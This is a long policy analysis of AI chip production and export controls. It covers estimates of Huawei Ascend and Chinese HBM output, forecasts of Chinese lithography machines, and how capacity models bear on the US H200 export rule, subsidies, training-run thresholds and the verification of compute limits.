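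Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's later estimates of the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The model allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity was 5,000 until December 2025 and then rose steadily, it averaged about 9,000 wafers a month over that period. Multiplying the year-end figure of 30,000 by twelve would therefore overstate the wafers available for 2026 chips more than threefold.

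Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026 using most of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller HBM maker. Epoch AI's total for Huawei is six times higher because Huawei also changed how it makes its chips.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably of the kind used in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
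| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT, so it is better at processing prompts than at writing answers. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are therefore less useful for many tasks than you would expect from their H100e.

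### Memory or logic?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both think HBM limits Huawei's output in 2026. The 950PR is good evidence for this, since Huawei would have little reason to accept slower memory if it could get enough HBM. Patel and colleagues also note that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or TSMC's services. But a government may ask for what it expects to get, so the request is weaker evidence than the 950PR.

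McGuire puts more weight on SMIC, arguing that the fall in performance from the 910C to the 950 may show that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips in volume. The smaller dies suggest that yield was a problem, but Huawei seems to have solved it by accepting a weaker chip, which left memory as the tighter limit.

Memory should matter less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power per gigabyte:

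2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200 times

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times

By 2028 the second factor is nearly as large as the first. Huawei could reduce the second factor by putting less memory on each chip, but that would take more logic dies and could make SMIC the bottleneck.

Huawei's planned chips will also use more of SMIC's wafers. Huawei aims to double performance with each of the next two generations, and has brought the first, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to become only about 20% denser by the 970, due in 2028. Without better designs, a 970 with four times the performance of a 950 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon, so a wafer that makes 24 Ascend 950s would make about seven 970s.

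Even a very fast expansion of memory production would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times the amount used for HBM at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

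### Competing estimates

The table gives estimates of finished chips, in millions. Some sources count dies instead, and a 910C or 950 needs two. For example, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in total. The 910Cs would use 1.2 million dies, and the remaining 400,000 would make 200,000 to 400,000 other chips, depending on whether each uses one die or two.

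| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 0.2 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 0.3 to 0.4 | – | – |
| Huawei's plan, reported by Bloomberg in September 2025 | About 0.3 (910C only) | 0.8 to 1.0 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.3 (Chinese HBM only) | – |
| McGuire, median case | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
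| McGuire, high case | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 (Chinese HBM only) |

Epoch AI gives no chip count for 2027, so the last figure extends its assumptions by a year. Chips finished in 2027 would come from about 3.5 times as many HBM wafers as those finished in 2026, and Huawei's share would be slightly smaller. The range runs from 144 GB of memory per chip at the low end to 96 GB at the high end. The estimate leaves out smuggled memory, slower memory and better yields, so it is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

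Much of the spread arises because the sources count different things. Patel and colleagues' low figure for 2026 covers only chips with Chinese HBM and is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 for the same category. McGuire reports SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 chips, but Patel and colleagues estimate 805,000 for that year, and their range for 2026 is similar to the one McGuire reports. The 2025 estimates also depend on how many TSMC dies and foreign memory stacks Huawei had already turned into chips. McGuire chose a generous high case to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even if most analysts had underestimated it.

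Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on estimates of its chip sales. Its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and was expected to reach about $12 billion in 2026, according to Arámburo (2026), citing the Financial Times. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips in 2025 looks too low, because it would imply a price of $37,500 each, nearly as much as Epoch AI's $40,000 for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. Sales of 400,000 would imply about $19,000 each and 800,000 about $9,400, and either seems possible. Revenue may exclude chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres, which would favour the higher count.

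Huawei has also said that customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix design, they contain more than 384,000 in total. But Huawei did not say how many chips each system has, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, and the total covers more than one year.

The two estimates of about 800,000 for 2025 are probably the best available, though they may not be independent, since Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis. For 2026, 1.5 million is plausible and matches what Huawei expects, according to the Wall Street Journal. Half of that total is a planned 750,000 units of the 950PR.

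### When could China make its own lithography machines?

SMIC makes its wafers on machines that ASML sold to China, so its long-term growth depends on further imports or on Chinese replacements. The most detailed public forecast of those replacements is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026), by the AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate. It forecasts when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, because a prototype can come a decade or more before useful production.

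The forecasters assume that Chinese companies will take as long as ASML and its customers did. They measure that time in two ways. The industry method counts the years from the start of development to commercial production. Global work on DUV led to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after the first research machine and 27 years after ASML first sold an early type. The forecasters add the 30 years to 2002, when the Chinese lithography company SMEE was founded, and the 27 years to 2011, when SMEE produced its first comparable machine. The machine method matches China's best prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed from that point.

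| Goal | Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Industry | 2002 + 30, 2011 + 27 | 2032 to 2038 |
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Machine | 2025 + 8, 2025 + 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | Industry | 2015 + 23, 2021 + 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | Machine | 2025 + 12, 2025 + 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

These ranges understate the uncertainty because they all rest on the history of one company, ASML. The 2032 date also counts as progress more than two decades in which SMEE never sold an immersion machine. However, SMEE could move faster than ASML did, because ASML's pace partly reflects when its customers wanted 7 nm chips, and Chinese chipmakers want them now.

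The forecasters treat the dates as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, can hire its former staff and take apart its older machines, and have heavy state support. But Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use inferior domestic machines, which deprives the machines' makers of testing they need, and China's suppliers of optics and materials have much less experience than ASML's.

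Other forecasters expect faster progress. Analysts at the bank UBS think China could mass-produce immersion DUV machines within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel has predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The predictions conflict less than they appear to, because making many DUV machines is easier than using them to mass-produce 7 nm chips, and ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

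In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion lithography machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML deploys in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The machines print 28 nm features in one exposure and could reportedly reach 7 nm with several exposures. SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker were due to test the first machines, which still contain important Japanese parts. The AI Futures Project had already taken into account a 28 nm prototype and reports that mass production would start in 2027, so the news doesn't change its forecast much, and test results from SMIC would be more informative.

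A Chinese EUV prototype completed in early 2025 has produced light but no chips. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines.

### Where the chips end up

China's computing power also includes chips made elsewhere. Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of domestic production and found that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

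Customs records miss some smuggled chips, but comparing two countries' records can reveal some of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it could have other causes.

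In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, implying that the country had roughly 2 million H100e, or 10% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper, mainly because Nvidia's official exports paused, according to Epoch AI. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate the computing power available to Chinese developers.

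Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei fills with its own 910B and 910C chips. It counts a building as running when the building looks finished and coloured smears in the images show that its cooling fans are turning. It estimates computing power from the site's power capacity, company statements and the chips available. One building was running in June 2025, with about 19,000 H100e. By August 2026, three were running, with 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

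The site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If all its chips were 910Cs, it would have roughly 100,000, an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output. It provides about 480,000 H100e per gigawatt before counting the power for cooling, while a gigawatt data centre full of B300s would provide about 900,000 with cooling included.

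Epoch AI expects another building to open in December 2026 and one more in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100e. The 2028 building can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips. Epoch AI assumes Huawei will fill only 76% of it, the reported rack occupancy in the area, so the building would add about 38,000 H100e.

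## Which government decisions can these forecasts support?

Because China is short of AI chips, Washington has to judge whether American companies should sell it some of theirs, and whether American buyers would get fewer chips as a result. A capacity model can partly answer these questions, but its usefulness depends on the kind of number an official needs.

Some decisions need only a ceiling, the most that factories could produce. Others need a relative share, such as one company's portion of world supply. A point forecast, a single expected figure, is the hardest to get right because an error in total output feeds directly into it. A 20% error may matter little for a ceiling, and it can largely cancel out of a share if the same mistake affects both the company's output and the world total.

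| Decision | Number needed | Period | Error it can tolerate | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence: would the sale take capacity from US customers? | The input that limits US supply, and how much of it each exported chip uses | Two to four quarters ahead | Almost none about the input, a lot about totals | In part |
| Export licence: is the sale within a cap set by past US sales? | A relative share | To date | A few per cent | No, but the exporter's own records do |
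| Subsidy to depend less on one supplier | A relative share | Five to ten years | Ten percentage points or more | Yes |
| Subsidy to end a shortage | A point forecast | Three to five years | Well under a factor of two | No |
| Threshold for rules on large training runs | The rough size of the largest runs | One to two years | About a factor of two | Yes, if regulators review it every year |
| Limit on computing power that inspectors verify | A count of chips | Now | A few per cent of the world total | No, though models can supply a ceiling |

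### What the H200 rule requires

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now decides case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H200 scores about 16,000 and a B300 about 40,000.

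Applicants must certify, with supporting data, that the exports will not delay any US customer's existing or new order for their advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from making similar or more advanced chips for US users. The processing performance a company sends to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same product. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

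The term "foundry capacity" may not include memory, because a foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, while memory companies sell HBM as their own product. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the broader phrase "semiconductor production capacity" in its press release. If memory did not count, the condition would leave out the input that was scarcest in late 2025.

Taken literally, the ban on "any delay" covers even a single late order, and no outside estimate of chip supply is accurate enough to rule one out. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) criticises the rule on similar grounds, arguing that applying it faithfully would probably block most or all exports, while applying it loosely would address none of the concerns behind the controls.

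### What a million H200s would displace

BIS published no method for deciding when exports take capacity from US customers. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) proposes one. Under this method, new production for China displaces chips for US customers if both use the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone into the US customers' chips.

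Memory gives the simplest example. An H200 carries 141 GB of HBM and a B300 carries 288 GB:

1,000,000 × 141 GB = 141 million GB

141 million GB ÷ 288 GB = about 490,000 B300s

At about 2.5 H100e each, the lost B300s would amount to 1.24 million H100e, compared with the 1 million that China gained. But this gap depends on yield. If 97% of H200 packages work but only 80% of B300 packages do, the same memory makes about 400,000 B300s, and the American loss almost equals the Chinese gain.

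The calculation also assumes that the memory is interchangeable, which is only partly true. The H200 uses stacks of eight memory dies and the B300 uses stacks of twelve. According to the Institute for Progress, suppliers build both from the same dies on largely the same equipment, so they can switch between them if customers ask early enough. A finished stack of eight can't be turned into a stack of twelve. The older B200 uses the same eight-high stacks as the H200, so Nvidia could move them from one chip to the other without involving its suppliers. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so making 100,000 H200s could delay at most 75,000 B200s.

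Even if memory is interchangeable, making H200s does not reduce Blackwell output when some other part is the bottleneck. For example, if Nvidia cannot get enough CoWoS-L packaging for its Blackwell chips, cancelling a million H200s would free a great deal of memory, but Nvidia could not use it to make more Blackwells. The table shows how the result changes with the bottleneck.

| Scarce input | What a million new H200s displace | Reason |
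|---|---|---|
| HBM3E memory dies | About 490,000 B300s | The B300 has about twice as much memory |
| Finished eight-high HBM3E stacks | Up to 750,000 B200s | Six stacks per chip against eight |
| N5-family wafers | About 500,000 B200s or B300s | One logic die per chip against two |
| N3 wafers | Nothing at first | The H200 uses no N3 wafers, but making it can delay the conversion of N5 lines to N3 |
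| CoWoS-L packaging | Little or nothing at first | The H200 uses CoWoS-S |
| Power for US data centres | No running chips | The extra chips would wait for electricity |

The Institute for Progress judges that new H200 production in 2026 would almost certainly displace American chips, because wafers, memory and packaging are all in short supply. Its best evidence is that Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity at TSMC to Rubin chips in March 2026. The two chips use different nodes, so the move probably involved packaging or tools that TSMC can convert, and it does not show that memory was the limit. Some displacement looks very likely in 2026, but the figure of 490,000 B300s is closer to an upper estimate than to a forecast.

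This figure comes from two product specifications and hardly depends on estimates of world capacity. The model is needed only to identify the bottleneck. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory in a million H200s would cost about $2.1 billion, or 6% of world HBM sales in 2025. Even a real change of that size would be hard to detect in estimates whose errors are often 10% or more.

The rule also protects only chips for use in the United States. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is there, so if the displaced B300s were distributed the same way, the rule would cover roughly 370,000 of the 490,000.

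### Stock, caps and actual shipments

Chips that Nvidia has already made need no more memory or wafers. Selling China the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock would therefore hurt American customers only if some of them wanted to buy at the same price. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests weak demand for new ones. Yet the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during the year. The Institute for Progress concludes that there is only weak public evidence that sales from stock would displace American buyers, and that BIS should ask for Nvidia's orders and prices.

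Nvidia then made about 250,000 more H200s between early January and early March 2026, before it paused production. The memory in those chips could have gone into about 120,000 B300s. That memory was used up whether or not the chips were exported to China, so a licensing decision protects US supply only if it comes before production starts. Officials therefore need to predict the bottleneck about six months ahead.

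Applying the 50% cap requires less foresight, but outsiders cannot check compliance well. The Institute for Progress took Epoch AI's estimate of H100 and H200 sales, assumed that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went to US users, and arrived at a limit of 787,500 H200s. Adding AMD's comparable chip gives about 817,000, and the institute allows for up to a million. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the possible total as high as 2 million. By 11 May 2026, BIS had received applications for 3.4 million chips and approved 879,000, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). That is 8% above the central estimate, which is too small a gap to show that BIS exceeded the cap, though Nvidia could settle the question from its invoices.

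Few of the approved chips arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that it grants case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and then halted shipments, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

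At $27,000 each, that revenue represents about 90,000 chips. If Nvidia had made all of them from scratch, their memory would have been enough for about 44,000 B300s. A forecast based on the approvals would have given about 430,000. Beijing's import policy evidently affected the outcome more than anything a factory model could include.

### The CNAS report and its critics

In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has replaced electricity as the main limit on the growth of AI computing. It attributes the shortage to low capital spending by TSMC and the memory companies in 2023 and 2024, and points out that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. It expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2026.

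These forecasts can support five recommendations. Congress should give more money to the National AI Research Resource, which provides academics with computing power. The programme's $30 million for 2026 is about one dollar for every $23,000 that large cloud companies plan to invest. The United States should stop selling AI chips to China and other rival states, but keep selling them to allies, where American companies build some of their data centres. To limit smuggling, it should require chips to report their location and allow sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only to approved chip designers. It should also use Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains, to keep allied governments from all subsidising the same bottleneck.

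These recommendations depend on forecasts to different degrees. The research funding depends on rental prices, which anyone can observe, and the HBM list works because few companies buy raw HBM. The argument against sales to China depends most on capacity, and CNAS overstates it by saying that every chip exported is one fewer for American companies and their allies. Exporting new H200s means losing about half as many B300s, and exporting old stock may mean losing none. CNAS is more convincing when it doubts that any company could credibly certify that its exports leave American customers no worse off.

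Chipmakers defend the sales without really disputing the shortage. Nvidia praised the January decision for supporting American jobs and manufacturing, and said that selling to vetted customers "strikes a thoughtful balance", according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Two months later Jensen Huang said of customer demand, "we are going to be short". Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which could be true even if they delayed some American orders.

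ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, challenged the remedy more directly a year before CNAS wrote, arguing that export controls cost American companies revenue and give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions to develop them and that buying American chips does not create lasting dependence. China's import restrictions on the H200 support CNAS's reply, since a government that turns chips away is protecting its domestic industry regardless of US policy. But those restrictions don't show how much US controls speed up that industry's growth.

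Other analysts would judge chip sales to China by their effect on the balance of computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that what matters is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. AI Frontiers proposes that the government manage the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which it estimates at between 9:1 and 12:1. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about 7:1, based on 14.4 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China at the end of 2025.

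A million H200s exported to China would cut that ratio to 4.8 if they displaced nothing, and to 4.4 if they displaced 490,000 B300s that would all have stayed in the United States. Most of the change comes from China's gain, so an official who cares about the ratio does not need to identify which bottleneck limits production, which is the least certain step in the calculation. China's own production matters much more. In March, the Institute for Progress expected a million exported chips to provide about four times as much computing power as China could make in 2026, but under Epoch AI's September estimate the two amounts would be roughly equal.

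### Subsidies for new factories

One reason governments subsidise chip factories is to depend less on a single foreign supplier. For that decision they need to know the supplier's market share, and present estimates are good enough. The case for a second source is the same whether TSMC does 85% or 95% of advanced packaging. Even if a subsidised rival took 30% of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration would fall only from about 8,100 to 5,800, which is still more than three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

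Akimitsu adds that competition law cannot do this, because the dominant suppliers are abroad or under state control. Public debate has focused on AI developers and cloud companies, whose markets score only about 1,150 and 1,410 on the same index. Akimitsu's evidence on minerals also suggests that governments can change such concentration, since mineral deposits are much less concentrated than refining.

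To end a shortage, officials need to know how many chips the world will want when a new factory opens. If demand grew by 30% to 100% a year, the range Epoch AI gave in 2024, it would be between 2.9 and 16 times its present level after four years. No factory plan can cover a range that wide, and the accuracy of published forecasts has been measured over only a year or two.

The shortage can also shift to another part of the supply chain during construction. A government that funded a packaging plant in 2023 would have seen it open in about 2025, just as memory became scarcer. Packaging ran short again in 2026, so luck would probably have made the investment worthwhile.

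CNAS describes how carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, could not get them back when sales recovered, and then ordered more than they needed. Chipmakers built for those orders and lost money. Governments can avoid some of these losses by requiring signed customer contracts before they pay subsidies. CNAS reports that customers have booked all the output of TSMC's fourth planned Arizona factory before construction has begun. Such a factory may not need a subsidy.

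### Thresholds for large training runs

Some legal duties apply only to AI models trained with more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. Governments setting such a threshold want to know how many developers will cross it, and when.

World chip supply is a poor guide to how many developers will train models with 10²⁶ operations. Such a run takes about 35,000 H100s working at a third of their peak 16-bit speed for 100 days. The 16 million H100 equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025 could have handled more than 450 such runs at once. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, could have finished one in under six days by using all its chips. Renting 35,000 H200s for 100 days at $4 an hour each would cost about $330 million,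 so money and the decision to spend it on one model limit the number of such runs far more than chip production does.

Models are more useful for predicting when a developer will cross a regulatory threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, the rate the Institute for Progress reports since 2020, a developer whose runs are a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 1.4 years. An error of a factor of two in estimating the developer's present computing power moves that date by only about five months. If runs instead grew 2.5 times a year, close to the recent growth in chip supply, the developer would cross the threshold in 2.5 years. Regulators who review the threshold annually can adjust for either error. The forecasts are too uncertain to support a law that fixes a schedule of thresholds to 2030, because Epoch AI's range for the largest possible run that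 year spans a factor of 20.

Governments can also infer little from total computing power about how developers use it. OpenAI spent most of its computing power in 2024 on research, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the Institute for Progress expects running trained models to take up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Governments don't need a forecast to enforce a threshold, because developers know how many operations they have used and can report them.

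### Limits that inspectors would have to verify

The most demanding use would be verifying an agreement between governments to limit AI computing power. Inspectors would have to be confident that no party had a large hidden stock of chips, and estimates from company accounts are much too coarse for that. A 10% error in the estimate of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the time.

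Memory sales data leave a similar gap. Epoch AI could not assign 10% of 2025 HBM sales, worth some $3.5 billion, to the four big US designers. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for about 800,000 B300s, or 2 million H100e. Much of it probably has an innocent explanation, but an inspector could not rule out a hidden stock on that basis.

Reports from the factories would narrow the gap considerably, because so few companies make the parts. Inspectors could compare the HBM stacks that memory companies ship with the accelerators that designers declare. They would also need to see the scrapped packages, because a packaging company could report more failures than it had. If it said that 95% of its packages worked when the true figure was 98%, it could make about 3% more chips than it declared. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, and 3% of that is about 700,000,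 roughly the size of a leading developer's fleet a year earlier.

They would also need to know where the chips went. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that this would take entirely new technology and that users could easily fake the result, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which summarises reporting by Semafor. Its lobbyists also warned that tracking would make chips less secure. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome, but its objection about faking is still worth answering, because a treaty would have to work against governments that want to cheat.

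Capacity models can still help with such an agreement by setting a ceiling on production based on the number of EUV machines, which are large, few and hard to hide. That ceiling does not cover existing chips, so any agreement would need a separate inventory of those.

### Objections to using the models

Much of the data belongs to companies that have no duty to share it, which is the most serious problem for the H200 rule. Nvidia can report its own orders, stock and prices, but not what TSMC or SK Hynix would do with the capacity that a refused licence would free. The Institute for Progress therefore lists questions for BIS to put to suppliers, such as how full their lines are and which other US customers want the same wafers. BIS has some power to ask, since applicants must provide supporting data and BIS may check that data by any method it considers appropriate.

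There is little sign that BIS planned to use this power on a large scale. It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, which is too little time for a study of world chip supply. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. BIS says that it routinely works with companies on licence conditions and that four government departments approve the final versions.

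Commercial interests affect much of the evidence too. CNAS's appendix contains 16 statements about shortages, all from executives who sell chips or computing power or are raising money to buy them. CNAS and the Institute for Progress are not independent of each other. CNAS cites the institute's paper on the H200 and thanks both its authors for feedback, and both organisations rely on SemiAnalysis for figures on TSMC's N3 node. Statements against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. Huang's remark that Nvidia would be short of chips is an example, because Nvidia must certify ample American supply to get a licence.

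Publishing a forecast, or a rule based on one, can also change what happens. CNAS notes that companies which expect an electricity shortage order fewer chips, so chipmakers have less reason to expand, and a chip shortage follows. China stockpiled HBM before the 2024 controls in response to an announced rule. BIS avoided that problem in January 2026 by making its rule effective on publication, but the rule's 50% cap creates another incentive. For every two H200s Nvidia sells to American customers, it can sell one more to China, so discounting them in America could raise the limit on its sales to China. Widening a forecast's range does not help with such reactions, so officials have to consider how companies will respond before choosing a measure.

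A rule that names a specific bottleneck also goes out of date quickly. One that named HBM would have protected the wrong part in early 2025, when packaging was scarcer. The three tests proposed by the Institute for Progress work better because they apply to whichever shared input is scarce, but somebody has to keep checking which one that is. Epoch AI's component data stop at the end of 2025, so an official deciding in May 2026 would have had figures at least four months old. Quarterly reports from TSMC and the three memory companies would be a better basis, and the cost would be modest because only four companies would report. The United States can ask for such reports, but TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are foreign companies, and the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would have a say.

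When the evidence remains uncertain, officials can still decide who bears the risk of a mistake. The Institute for Progress suggests that if an exporter cannot supply the information, BIS should consider counting that against the application. BIS could then apply the rule without a precise forecast. However, this would also stop most sales of newly made chips while supplies are short, because no exporter can prove what TSMC would otherwise have done. Nvidia could fairly object that BIS was, in effect, presuming refusal again.
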